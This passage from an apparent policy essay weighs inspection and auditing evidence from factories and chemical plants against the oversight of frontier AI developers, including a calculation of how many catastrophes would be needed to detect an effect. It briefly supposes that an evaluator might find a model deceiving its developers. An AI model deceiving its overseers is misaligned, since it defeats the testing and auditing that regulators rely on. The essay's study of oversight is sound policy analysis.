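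The closest parallel in AI is delaying a model that could protect people from other AI systems, for instance by finding security flaws for companies to fix. Amodei argued in 2023 that powerful AI is often the best remedy for the risks of powerful AI, and his argument depends on cases like this. Attackers could also use the same model to find flaws, so a delay would protect some systems and leave others exposed. The drug study cannot show which effect would be larger.

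### What carries over to frontier AI

Researchers could detect a 9 percent fall in injuries because injuries are common. Catastrophes are too rare for the same method. Imagine two equally large groups of AI developers, only one of which has inspections, and suppose the uninspected group causes *N* independent disasters. If inspection prevents a share *r* of disasters, the expected difference between the groups is *rN*. Chance alone makes that difference vary by about √((2 − *r*)*N*). By the usual statistical standard, the difference has to be about 1.96 times as large as that variation, so

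*N* = 3.84(2 − *r*)/*r*².

| Share of disasters that inspection prevents | Disasters without inspection | Disasters with inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 730 | 657 |
| 25% | 108 | 81 |
| 50% | 23 | 12 |

Even if inspection halved the number of AI catastrophes, about 35 would have to happen before researchers could detect the effect. Evidence about AI oversight will therefore have to come from more frequent events, such as near misses, security flaws and failed tests. King and Lenox likewise used emissions as their measure because serious chemical accidents are too rare to reveal much about a company. But a company with few minor incidents may still be badly prepared for a disaster.

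The remedies for AI risks are also less certain than those for workplace hazards. An inspector who finds an unguarded saw knows to order a guard, but an evaluator who finds that a model deceives its developers may have nothing better to recommend than more testing or a delay. The 9 percent reduction in injuries therefore can't be used to estimate how much inspection would reduce the risks of AI. The Californian evidence applies best to the parts of a developer's work where good practice is fairly settled, such as controlling who can reach a model's weights or removing a former employee's access.

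The finding about auditors should transfer best to AI, because it concerns auditors' incentives and does not depend on how often disasters happen. The incentives may be worse there, because an auditor that earns equal fees from five developers loses a fifth of its income if it offends one. OpenAI's 2026 plan would have each large developer hire and pay its own auditor, as the Gujarati plants did under the old system.

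Some AI tests would be easier to check than factory smoke, which changes from day to day, because an outside team can run the same test on the same version of a model. Suppose developers file 200 test results a year and a regulator picks 40 at random to be repeated, the same proportion as in Gujarat. If 20 of the 200 are false and a repeat always exposes a false result, the chance of missing all 20 is about 1 percent. But this works only for claims that someone can measure again. If an auditor accepts a developer's judgement that the remaining risk is tolerable, a second team can disagree but cannot show that the report was false.

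There are so few frontier developers that a regulator could inspect all of them, whereas Gujarat's regulator had to choose among hundreds of plants. It would still have to choose which models, tests and security systems to examine at each company. If it knew little about what the company was doing internally, it could waste most of its visits.

The evidence on self-regulation applies less directly to frontier AI. King and Lenox see several advantages in INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, but frontier AI shares only one of them, the small number of companies. The White House accord of autumn 2026, like the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, has no government sanctions behind it, although it includes a promise of outside auditors. Dirtier chemical companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, which is a reason not to treat a signature on the accord as a sign that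 a company is careful.

Johnson's figure of 210 inspections has no equivalent in frontier AI, which has only a handful of leading companies that the press already follows closely. The workers' reaction might matter even more, though, because skilled AI researchers can move to a rival and, by Amodei's account, safety practices influence where many of them work. Publishing a confirmed violation could therefore hurt a developer more than SB 53's maximum fine, but someone has to find the violation first.

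The studies of inspection and auditing do not support the idea that outside checks generally make companies careless. Their weakest result was the slight improvement from random inspections in Gujarat. But they tested checks that could lead to penalties, and none tested a single official approval before a product's release. The evidence for regularly inspecting AI developers is therefore better than the evidence for relying on one approval. A regulator could improve the evidence by repeating randomly chosen tests and publishing how often the new results disagreed with the originals.
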